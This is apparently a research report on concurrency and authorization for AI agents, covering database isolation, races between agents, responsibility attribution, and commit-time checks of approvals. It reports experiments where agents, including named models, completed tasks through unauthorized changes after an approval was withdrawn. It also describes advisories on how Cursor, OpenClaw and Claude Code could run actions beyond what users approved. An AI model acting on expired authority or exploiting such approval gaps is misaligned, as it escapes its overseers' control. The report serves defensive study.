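The lost update also produces a cycle. T1 must come before T2 because it read the counter before T2 changed it, but it must also come after T2 because it overwrote T2's value. Snapshot isolation catches this cycle because both transactions wrote to the same row. It misses the cycle in write skew because both arrows are antidependencies, which connect one transaction's read to another's write.

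### How PostgreSQL detects write skew

Programmers can prevent write skew without serializable isolation. They can lock the rows that a transaction reads, or make both transactions update the same extra row so that their writes conflict. If the database supports a constraint that expresses the rule that write skew would break, it can enforce that rule at any isolation level.

Locks and extra rows require programmers to know which transactions might conflict. Ports and Grittner explain why that was impractical for Wisconsin's court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries. People also typed one-off queries, which no advance analysis could cover. Agents that write their own queries make such an analysis even harder.

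PostgreSQL's serializable level runs each transaction under snapshot isolation and checks for signs of a dependency cycle, a method called serializable snapshot isolation. It relies on a theorem by Fekete and colleagues that every cycle possible under snapshot isolation contains two antidependencies in a row. PostgreSQL therefore looks for a transaction with both an incoming and an outgoing antidependency. When two concurrent withdrawals cause write skew, both fit this description.

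PostgreSQL detects antidependencies by recording what each transaction reads, including the parts of an index it searches, so that it can notice new rows that would have matched. These records are called SIREAD locks, although they do not block other transactions. When another transaction writes to recorded data, PostgreSQL notes an antidependency. If the write came before the read, PostgreSQL can detect the antidependency from the row versions it keeps. It may need to retain the records after a transaction commits, since a transaction that is still running can complete the dangerous pattern of antidependencies.

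When PostgreSQL finds the pattern and cannot rule out a cycle, it aborts one of the transactions with a serialization error. Suppose the withdrawal from A commits and the withdrawal from B fails. When the program tries again, it reads 40 and 60, calculates that another withdrawal would leave only 80, and rejects it.

Some of these aborts are unnecessary, because two antidependencies in a row do not always belong to a cycle. In Ports and Grittner's tests, well under 1% of transactions failed, and performance was less than 7% lower than under snapshot isolation.

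The retry works only if the program repeats its check. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* tells developers to retry the whole transaction, including the logic that chooses the commands and values. PostgreSQL offers no automatic retry because it cannot repeat that logic. If an agent chose the withdrawal amount, the logic includes the model's reasoning. Software that only resends the withdrawal skips that reasoning, so the withdrawal could go through based on the old total.

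A program must also wait for the commit before relying on anything it read, since PostgreSQL may still abort the transaction. A gate that reads the balances inside a serializable transaction and approves an action before the commit may be relying on an invalid reading. Read-only transactions that a developer marks as deferrable are an exception. They wait for a snapshot that cannot lead to such an error, and everything they read from it can be relied on immediately. In one of Ports and Grittner's tests under heavy load, the wait was usually between one and six seconds.

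The guarantee covers only transactions that run at the serializable level. If one agent's tools use that level and another's use read committed, write skew between the two agents is still possible.

### Strict serializability

Serializability requires transactions to have the same effect as if they had run one at a time in some order, but not necessarily the order in which they happened. Jepsen, a project that tests databases, notes that a read can miss a write that another process finished before the read began. The result may still be serializable, because the read can come before the write in the equivalent one-at-a-time order.

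Strict serializability rules this out. As Jepsen's *Strong Serializability* defines it, a transaction that finishes before another begins must also come first in the equivalent serial order. Suppose a manager revokes an agent's permission to issue refunds, the database confirms the change, and a gate checks the permission a minute later. Plain serializability allows the gate to read the old permission, but under strict serializability it must read the updated one.

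Even this does not help if the manager revokes the permission after the gate's check and the refund then runs in a separate transaction.

### Web shops that checked outside the transaction

Ordinary software often has this problem. Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 popular e-commerce programs used by about two million websites. They recorded the database commands behind actions such as filling a cart and checking out, then used a tool to search the logs for errors that could occur if several requests ran at once. They looked for violations of three rules: stock counts must match orders, customers must not overspend vouchers, and the amount charged must match the contents of the cart.

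They found and confirmed 22 vulnerabilities across 11 of the programs. Five arose because the database ran at a weak isolation level. Four of those were lost updates and one was a phantom, and a fully serializable database would have prevented them all. The other 17 arose because the program had not put the relevant reads and writes in the same transaction, so raising the isolation level would not have fixed them.

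Magento, for example, locked the product's row before changing the stock count, but it had already checked the count outside the transaction. One user had seen the effect in an ordinary sale, which left a product with a stock count of −14.

Some programs avoided particular errors with simple measures. Three kept the price and the list of items consistent by reading the cart once and using that reading for both. Spree, the only program in which the researchers found no vulnerability, locked the stock row correctly. It also checked a voucher's limit before and after marking the voucher as used, and again near the end of checkout, so a race could make the checkout fail but not let a customer overspend.

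Warszawski and Bailis tested their own installations, not live shops, whose owners may have changed the code. The programs have probably also changed since 2017, but later research suggests that the general problem persists. *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) examines 93 real concurrency bugs in database applications and notes that many applications still run at weak isolation levels such as read committed. *RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee, 2025) describes races between web requests as a significant security threat that existing detection tools often miss.

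### An agent's plan spans several transactions

By default, PostgreSQL and MySQL treat each command as its own transaction. An agent that reads in one tool call and writes in another therefore uses two transactions, unless a developer arranges otherwise. The isolation level applies within each transaction, so it doesn't prevent other clients from changing the data while the agent reasons between the read and the write.

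The two accounts can also end up with a total of 80 in a serializable database if two agents make the withdrawals. Both agents call a tool that reads the balances and find 60 in each account. Each decides that withdrawing 20 is safe and calls another tool to do it. The database runs four transactions, two reads followed by two writes. They run one at a time, so the graph has no cycle and the database does not abort any of them.

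The cycle reappears if each node stands for an agent's whole task. Warszawski and Bailis similarly grouped all the transactions behind one request in web shops. Lyu and colleagues apply the idea to agents, and count a concurrent run as correct if its outcome matches that of running the agents one after another in some order.

In a demonstration on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs software services, one agent had to repair every service running a faulty version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the faulty version number before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the new copy ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. As in write skew, the agents wrote to different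 things, and each relied on something that the other changed.

Even if each coding agent works on its own copy of a project and the results are merged, two edits to different files can merge cleanly when each makes the other wrong. Lyu and colleagues compare this method to read committed, but in some ways it is closer to snapshot isolation, since each agent starts from a fixed copy and the merge detects changes to the same lines.

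Databases work best with short transactions, so keeping one open for an agent's entire task can cause problems. PostgreSQL's documentation advises developers to put no more into a transaction than integrity requires and not to leave one idle. With locks, other users might have to wait while the model reasons. With snapshot isolation, a long transaction that changes frequently updated records will probably abort, because shorter transactions will change some of them first. The database also cannot undo an email or payment that the agent sent through another service.

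A more practical approach is to put only the final check and the write in one short transaction. Zheng and colleagues tested software that read the record, checked the safety conditions and wrote the change in a single serializable transaction. It made no unsafe writes under the conditions they specified. When the software ran the same check first and wrote separately, it was no safer than software with no check in trials where another writer changed the record in between.

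Peng and Wu (2026) note in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* that a serializable transaction can enforce a policy if the facts the policy depends on and the effect it governs belong to the same transactional system. A gate that approves a call before the tool opens its transaction does not meet this condition, even if the gate and the tool use the same database.

The final transaction also protects only the facts it reads. Suppose an email asks an agent to withdraw money, and a second email cancels the request while the agent is working. The transaction can confirm that the accounts will still hold at least 100, but the withdrawal will go through unless the tool also checks that the request still stands.

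## Why a change of state cannot always be traced to one action

When a race leaves a system in a bad state, its operators need to know what to undo and which agent or gate to change. The simplest method is to record the state before and after an action and attribute every difference to that action. If a file had ten lines before an agent's edit and twelve afterwards, operators would attribute the two extra lines to that edit.

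This before-and-after comparison rests on three assumptions: nobody else writes to the same state between the two recordings, the action has no delayed effects, and someone knows whether the action took place. All three usually hold when an agent works alone on local files, but any of them can fail when agents share a database or a cluster.

### Other writers, late effects and missing replies

Suppose a stock count falls from 10 to 7 while one agent sells one item and another sells two. Comparing the count before and after the first agent's action would attribute all three sales to that agent. A comparison can also count one change twice. In a lost update, two transactions both read a counter at 10 and write 11. Comparing the counter's value at each transaction's read with its value after the write attributes an increase of 1 to both, although the counter rose only once. If the comparison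 for the later transaction starts just before its write, it shows no change because the counter is already at 11.

Late effects are common in systems that accept a request first and act on it afterwards. Kubernetes runs control loops, which repeatedly compare the requested settings with what is running and correct any difference. A command to change a setting can return before the loops have finished, or even started. A call's effects can therefore go beyond the objects it names, as Lyu and colleagues point out. If the second recording is made too early, it misses these effects. A later recording captures more of them, but also more changes from other writers.

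When an agent sends a request and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, the server may still be working on it, or the server may have committed the change before the reply got lost. The agent can't tell these cases apart. Zheng and colleagues test the last case, which they call "timeout after commit".

If the agent sends the request again, the server may carry it out twice. Some operations are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting a value is idempotent, but creating an entry usually is not. In Lyu and colleagues' example, the server chooses each new entry's number, so two requests to create an entry produce two entries. Even repeating an overwrite can do harm, because it erases any newer value written in the meantime.

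Checking the state before retrying is of limited use. An agent that finds the entry already there does not know whether its own request or another agent's created it. If the entry is missing, the original request may still be on its way.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the client picks for an operation and attaches to the first request and every retry. The server stores the key with the result. When the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the operation.

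For this to work, the server has to save the key and the effect in the same transaction. Otherwise a crash could leave an effect with no key, and the retry would duplicate it. The server also has to keep each key for as long as a client might retry. The retry must carry the original key, which is easy for software that resends a stored request. But if an agent's model responds to a timeout by composing a new tool call, the software may attach a new key, and the server will treat the call as a separate operation.

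A key shows whether a particular request took effect, but not whether it should have. A delayed request with a valid key can still commit after the facts that justified it have changed.

### Two correct agents and a bad image

Even a complete and accurate list of who changed what can leave the cause unclear, as in Lyu and colleagues' Kubernetes demonstration from June 2026. A faulty rollout had put a bad container image (a packaged copy of a service's software) on three services named geo, profile and reservation. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a separate copy that takes a small share of live traffic so that operators can test a release) for geo. B's instructions were to read geo's current image and create a copy of geo with the same image. The copy would run no instances until the next release window.

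| Time | What happened | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty rollout was already in place | Three services had the bad image |
| Before 6.1 s | A listed the services | A planned to repair three services |
| 4.5 s | B read geo's image | B had the name of the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B created the canary | The canary had the bad image too |
| 8.2 s | A repaired the three services on its list | Only the canary still had the bad image |
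| End of the run | A listed the services again, saw the canary and judged it outside the incident | Both agents reported success |

(A second account in the same paper puts A's repair at 15.7 seconds, but the order of events is the same.)

If A and B had run one after the other, in either order, no bad image would have remained. With A first, B would have copied the correct image, and with B first, A would have repaired the canary along with the three other faulty services. The mistake also triggered no alarm, because a canary with no running instances doesn't raise one until live traffic reaches it.

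A before-and-after comparison of each write would correctly record that A made three repairs and B created a new service running a bad image. But B had been told to copy the current image, and its reading was accurate at the time. Lyu and colleagues conclude that every step was correct when it ran and that a stronger model would have done the same. A per-action gate that compared each step with the agent's instructions and the current state would have had no reason to block any of them.

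### What "the action responsible" could mean

Under the most familiar test of causation, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the canary case, the bad image survived because B read geo's image before the repair and because A made its list before the canary existed. Changing either fact would have prevented the outcome, so both count as causes. So do the faulty rollout, B's creation of the canary and A's final decision to leave it alone.

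Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, models a similar case with a forest fire. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both lightning (L) and a dropped match (MD), the equation for the fire is FF = min(L, MD), where each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Both events are causes. Halpern also reviews a measure of how responsible each cause is:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

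Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends directly on the event. In the wet forest N is 0, so the lightning and the match each have a responsibility of 1. B's early reading and A's early list would likewise each have a responsibility of 1. The measure does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the causes, so it cannot single out one action in this case.

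The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one event was enough to produce it. If lightning and a match each could have started a forest fire and both occurred, removing either one would not have prevented the fire, so the test counts neither as a cause. The same is true if two agents each shut down the same server. Under the definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, an event can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it were some of the other facts different. Both events then count as causes, each with a responsibility of 1/2. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before any single vote decided the result.

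A measure that scores agents one at a time can miss overdetermined outcomes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores moving agents by how much each restricts the others' options. In one example, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third, which cannot avoid a collision. Each of the two scores zero, since the other would have hit the third agent anyway. The paper recommends measures of group responsibility for such cases.

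The Halpern-Pearl definition can also give odd answers when several agents decide in sequence. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a case in which one agent poisons a victim's wine and another puts an antidote in the water. The definition counts placing the antidote as a cause of death, alongside the poisoning, if one holds the poisoning fixed. The paper rejects this result as counterintuitive.

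Any such verdict also depends on which facts the model includes. Halpern notes that one cannot use a model with no variable for smoking to identify smoking as the cause of a lung cancer. Similarly, an investigator who has only a list of writes cannot identify B's reading at 4.5 seconds as a cause of the bad canary.

Halpern separates responsibility from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. What someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. For the canary, this shifts attention from B's action to whether B should have been able to find out about the repair, which the people who set up the two agents can do something about.

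### Scores that look only at the final state

Test runs of agents are often scored by their final state, so they present the same difficulty. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (July 2026) reports an experiment with three tasks from τ-bench, a test suite in which agents handle customer service requests: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. The experiment added a permission, stored outside the shop's database, that the account holder could withdraw. In one condition, the permission disappeared just before the agent's first change.

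Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each went ahead in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. A smaller Qwen model made one unauthorized change and got credit for it too. The scorer compares only the contents of the database, which are the same whether or not a change was authorized.

In another condition, the agents could learn of the withdrawal by checking the permission's status. The four larger models then correctly held back in every run, but the scorer counted all of those runs as failures. This result shows that a correct final state is poor evidence that an agent was entitled to produce it. It does not show that τ-bench's ordinary scores are wrong, because τ-bench was not built to test withdrawn permission. Other experiments in the same paper avoid the problem by judging each change at the moment it commits, using logs from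 the services that own the permissions and the data.

In the tests by Zheng and colleagues (September 2026), a checker examines each write in a log to find unsafe ones. Safe completion, however, is measured from the final state, so a valid outcome counts even if another writer produced it. If a gate blocks an agent from promoting a data snapshot and another writer then promotes it correctly, the run can still count as a safe completion. This is reasonable for judging whether the system ended up in good order, but it can overstate what the agent or its gate achieved.

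### What records can recover

In Zheng and colleagues' PostgreSQL tests, the database automatically logs every change to a row in the main table, recording the transaction's number, the actor, and the row's old and new contents. An investigator can use this log to separate the writers' changes, even if they were only milliseconds apart. The investigator can also see from the old contents what each write replaced, which may differ from what the agent had seen when it planned the write.

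Such a log identifies the writer only as precisely as its actor field does. If several agents share one account, their writes look alike. If a control loop makes a change, the log may record the loop and not the agent whose request triggered it. Even when the log identifies the writer, other information may be more useful. In Amazon's 2025 outage, one worker had just put an old plan into effect by mistake when another, cleaning up that plan, deleted the live internet addresses.

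After identifying who wrote to the shared state, an investigator must know the order of events before working out what caused the change. Timestamps can mislead because clocks on different machines can show different times. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that does not depend on clocks. Event A happened before event B if A came first in the same process, if A was the sending of a message and B was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent.

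This order can rule out causes, since an event cannot have influenced anything it did not precede, but it cannot confirm them, because an agent may receive a message and not use it. It is also hard to apply to the canary case, where the trouble arose because information did not arrive in time. B had no information about the repair when it created the canary, and A had no information about the canary when it made its list.

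A fuller record would include what each agent had read before it wrote. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that compiles this record automatically as agents read and write shared documents over HTTP. Each time an agent reads a document, the server logs the document's name and version before it replies. When the agent later writes, the log shows which versions the server had already sent it.

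In Khan's example, four agents work on a software bug and share a description of the database. Two of them read version 3, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then switches the description to SQLite in version 4, and the first two write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. A log of writes would show three ordinary changes to three documents. The read log connects them by showing that the agents that wrote the script and tests had seen only version 3.

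But agents also rely on things they read much earlier, which stay in their conversation history. In 2,100 logged steps by agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, only 26.1% of the references to shared documents matched a read in the same step. When Khan counted every read since the start of the session, the log covered 99.8% of the documents that the agents reported using. However, a language model that checked these reports judged 32% of the claimed uses to be false, and a human judged 49% false. Khan therefore estimates that the log covers less than 70% of the reads that actually influenced the agents' work.

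A read log can also include too much. Lyu and colleagues reran the canary case with software that tracked reads. B had first looked over the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs conflicted with something B had read, though only the repair to geo affected the canary. The log records what the server delivered to an agent, but someone still has to work out which parts the agent relied on.

### Automatic failure attribution

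Researchers have begun to test whether language models can read the record of a failed run and name the agent and the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. Who&When, an early test set from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, labeled by human experts. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original Who&When study reported finding the right step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the set and 8.8% in the other.

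Failures can be hard to trace partly because the logs are incomplete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, because the logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. For their own set of 220 failures, they recorded both, along with each system's setup. With the full record, their main method identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and setup, it identified the right step in only 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

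The labels themselves are open to dispute. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch an earlier agent's mistake, they assign the failure to the later agent. Under this rule, one could blame A's final check for the bad canary, but only if A's job included checking services created during the repair.

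*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, and they often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. When the researchers sampled several answers per model and accepted more than one valid attribution, the models' answers agreed closely with the experts'. The researchers argue that scores on earlier tests were low mainly because those tests accepted only one step as correct.

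Another way to get firm labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes a run only if the error turned success into failure, so every labelled step passes a but-for test.

However, inserted errors can be too easy to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs from one agent system. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A word-counting classifier found it every time, even though it scored each step without comparing it with any other. In this system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error. Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and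 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A high score on such a test may therefore come from recognizing how an inserted error looks. This is little help in finding a race, because each step can look correct until someone compares it with what another agent was doing.

Broader questions seem easier. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that sort failures on a software engineering benchmark into categories, including defects in the task itself. The best setup let GPT-5.2 Codex run code and tests. It came close to human agreement, scoring 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the human annotators scored 0.929 with one another.

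These results are weak evidence about concurrent agents, because both Chen and colleagues and In and colleagues define a run as a series of turns in which exactly one agent or component acts at each step. An investigator could merge the canary's two histories into one such series, but no step in it would be wrong. *Who&When Pro* produces failures by inserting an error, so its method could not produce this kind either. If an investigator reran the case with B's call changed to use the correct image, the final state would be good, and the test would seem to confirm that B's call was the decisive error, even though B had copied the image it was told to copy.

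## Approvals that do not cover what is executed

A log can show which agent made a change without showing whether anyone had allowed it. In many products, a person gives permission by clicking "approve" or by setting a rule in advance. The gate lets an action run once it finds a matching approval. This is safe only if the approval covers that exact action and the facts on which the approval was based still hold when the action takes effect.

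*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 published advisories about flaws that let a product act outside an approval. The products are Cursor, a code editor; OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on several machines; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their developers have fixed all 17 flaws. Five were TOCTOU races, because something changed after the approval and the product still relied on that approval. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product went on to do, so the flaw did not depend on anything changing.

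### What the advisories describe

One of the five races resembles the old Unix file race. When a user approved a command to run a script, OpenClaw recorded the command but not the script's contents. Someone could then rewrite the script, and OpenClaw would run the new version. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a fix on March 7, 2026 covered shell scripts and a few other types but missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The maintainers found the gap the next day and fixed it on March 9. OpenClaw now compares the script with a snapshot of the approved file and refuses to run it if the two differ.

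Another race affected commands that OpenClaw queues for delivery to another machine, called a node. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), OpenClaw did not check queued commands against the current policy when it delivered them, so a command could go through after the operator had tightened the rules. NIST's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail* classifies the flaw as CWE-367, the catalogue entry for TOCTOU races, and gives it a low severity score. Since the fix, according to GCVE's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), OpenClaw checks each queued command against the current list of allowed commands at delivery. The node still runs the command slightly after this check, so a shorter gap remains.

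Cursor had one flaw of each kind, and version 1.3 fixed both. The race involved servers that give the editor extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) describes how someone could change a server's entry after the user had approved it, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. NIST's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail* records the other flaw. When a user installed a server from a link, the dialog left out the arguments of the command, so Cursor ran more than the user had been shown even if nothing changed after approval.

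Two more mismatches came from approvals that were too vague. OpenClaw's approvals did not always name the machine they were for, so an approval meant for one node could work on another, according to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026). According to NIST's *CVE-2026-40068*, when Claude Code checked whether a folder was trusted, it relied on a file in the repository without validating it, so a malicious repository could pass as a folder the user already trusted.

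Checking an action immediately before it executes can fix a race, but it can't fix an approval that was too vague from the start. The user of Cursor's installation dialog approved the installation just before it ran, but that approval did not cover the hidden arguments. In seven of the 17 cases, the developers therefore changed what the approver sees or what the stored approval records. Most of the other fixes compare the action with the approval at execution, and each fix checks only one fact.

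These advisories do not show how often such failures happen, partly because 13 of the 17 come from OpenClaw. The selection rules also required a fixed version, a named approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside that approval or policy, and they excluded forged approvals and actions that ran without approval. The study itself divided the cases into races and mismatches, though the division fits the vendors' labels fairly well. The vendors assigned CWE-367 to four of the five races and to none of the mismatches. MITRE's record classes the fifth race, Cursor's, as command injection.

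### What agent frameworks recheck

Many developers rely on a framework's approval code instead of writing their own. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* compares what several frameworks do after someone approves a call.

| Software | What it checks when the approved call runs |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | Matches approvals to waiting calls by their position, without rereading the policy or any outside state |
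| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | Runs every waiting action once the user confirms, without rereading either |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Looks up a decision stored under the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
| Claude Code | Works out again where a path leads when it opens a file, according to its documentation |

The last two checks are useful, but each catches only some changes. Fingerprinting the arguments detects when the agent has changed its request, but not when a script has been rewritten, because the command that runs the script stays the same. Checking a path again can catch a redirected link, but not a user's withdrawal of permission. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval is tied to.

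### Commit-time authorization

The paper proposes replacing these separate checks with a general rule, commit-time authorization. A service should carry out a protected action only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact action at the time of the commit. A justification has five parts, which the last column of the table applies to an agent trying to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system.

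| Part | What must hold at the commit | Ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to do so has permitted this exact effect and has not withdrawn the permission | Approval 3 permits the status change |
| Current premises | The outside facts that the approval assumed still hold | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The approval is final |
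| Exact binding | The request matches the permitted effect in identifier, target, operation and contents | The request makes that status change, on ticket 42 |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the line of work that the request comes from | No condition in this case |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. Whether an action also needs the other three depends on the application. For example, a path condition matters when a coordinating program starts several agents on the same problem and later cancels some of them.

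The binding covers facts stated in the request, such as its target and arguments. A premise is a fact about the outside world that the approver took for granted, such as what a script contains or where a path leads. The binding can be checked against the request alone, but someone has to think of each premise in advance and write it into the policy. In 14 of the 17 advisories, the vendor's fix checks something that commit-time authorization always requires. In the other three, all OpenClaw races, the fixes check premises: the contents of a script, the program that a command name resolves to, and the location of a working directory. A policy that omitted those facts would have allowed the same actions.

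When these facts belong to different services, each service can vouch for its own, but none can vouch for the whole justification.

### How separate checks can assemble an approval

Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to ticket 42 while the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8 but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

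| | Is the grant live? | Is the ticket version current? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | Passes if the gate checks each part separately |

Neither approval allows the change. Approval 3 applied to an older version of the ticket, and the owner has withdrawn approval 4, which covered version 8. But a gate that checks separately for a live grant and a current version can find the grant in approval 3 and the version in approval 4. Each result is accurate and up to date, but the gate then treats version 8 as approved when no approval of it is still in force. The paper calls this evidence pooling.

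The mistake is in the order of two logical quantifiers. If J stands for a justification, the correct rule and the faulty one are:

correct: there is a J such that every part of J is valid (∃J ∀part)

faulty: for every part, there is some J in which that part is valid (∀part ∃J)

The first implies the second, but not vice versa. To enforce the correct rule, each service signs its claim together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the gate rejects any set of claims whose identifiers differ. Alternatively, the grant itself can include the ticket's version, so that the two cannot be separated.

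The identifiers work only if the services use them properly. If two approvals share an identifier, or if a service pairs approval 3 with version 8, the mixed justification looks valid. The rule also allows an action when one justification fails but another is valid. If nobody had revoked approval 4, the gate would reject the mixed set but accept approval 4's own complete justification. If two people approve an action and one withdraws, the other approval still counts.

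Evidence pooling has appeared only in cases that the study constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it. In one constructed case, LangChain ran with the study's gate in front of a ticket service. The gate refused the mixed approval when it compared identifiers, but let the change through after that comparison was removed from the code. The error can therefore occur in working software, but there is no evidence yet that it has caused trouble in a real product.

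### CommitGate and the service that makes the change

CommitGate is the paper's prototype of a gate that follows this rule. When an agent proposes an action, trusted code collects signed claims from the services that own the facts. The agent can pass along the identifiers of possible justifications, but it cannot issue or alter the claims. CommitGate looks for the first complete justification and refuses the action if there is none. It also reports whether a required claim was missing or all were present but one failed, which can help an operator find the cause.

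A positive answer from CommitGate is provisional because someone could revoke the approval a moment later. The service that makes the change must therefore check the authority again, in the same atomic step as the write. A test on three small systems (a web page, a ticket service and a group of cooperating agents) shows how important this second check is. The test gave each defense 12 actions that it should allow and 12 that it should refuse.

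| Defense | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before the write | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the full check inside the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The zeros follow from the design. If a service refuses every write that breaks a rule, a test of the same rule should find no violations unless the code has a bug. The result shows that the prototype works as intended, but not that the rule is the right one, since a fact missing from the policy could also be missing from the test. The paper also gives a machine-checked proof of safety for its model, assuming that every protected change passes through the checking service.

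The table also shows that CommitGate added no safety here, because the full check inside the write did just as well alone. Its main benefit is that developers can reuse it. The same 227-line module worked in front of a Git repository, a database and the three small systems, though each needed its own code to supply the claims.

The paper on BSC-R, another design that rechecks authority at the commit, reports a much higher rate of invalid commits for its own reimplementation of the method, 44.5%, against 0% for a third design called CONTINUITY. The attack tests had been written for CONTINUITY. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final service, and that the tests include requirements beyond the five parts. Both points make the comparison hard to interpret, but a result of zero violations under one policy may still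 not hold under another.

### LangChain with and without the gate

The study measured the effect of LangChain's missing recheck with five ticket tasks in which the ticket or its approval changed between the request and the execution. It used five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Of the 25 runs, 23 reached the change. Without CommitGate, LangChain executed all 28 writes that came up for approval in those runs, although none was still authorized. When attached through LangChain's standard hook, CommitGate refused all 28.

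An agent can also invalidate its own approval without any outside change. Each of the five models sent two writes to the same ticket in one message, and the reviewer approved both at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer current. LangChain still made the second write every time, and the protected version blocked it every time.

That second write was not necessarily dangerous. The policy in these tests tied each approval to the ticket's whole version, so any change to the ticket cancelled the approval. Changes to a field that the agent had never read led to 16 refusals across the five models. These refusals appear to have blocked harmless actions, though they were correct under the declared policy. In a separate test of nine harmless changes, a policy that reacted to any change in the service blocked the action in all nine cases,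 while one that reacted only to changes in the facts the action depended on allowed it in all nine.

### Silent changes, notices and status tools

A gate matters less if agents notice on their own that an approval no longer holds. The study tested whether they do, using the same five models and 18 tasks on local services. Under the system prompt's rule, agents could make a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through each run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact it depended on. Each task had two versions of this mid-run event, giving 36 runs per model in each condition.

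In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, the agent received a factual notice of the change with the result of its preparation step. In the status condition, the agent received no notice but could query a status tool at any time. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent, without a gate, finished its task through an unauthorized change.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
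|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because a cybersecurity filter in Anthropic's interface, which also catches harmless security work, blocked some of its requests. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample and Fable's figures are hard to compare with those of the other models.

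What the agents could see partly explains the silent results. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or cancelled the line of work, and the agents could not detect this with their ordinary tools, so any agent that finished the task broke the rule unknowingly. In the other 14 runs, an agent could see the change by rereading the record. GPT still completed eight of those tasks without authority, Sonnet nine, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in six of the 11 that it answered.

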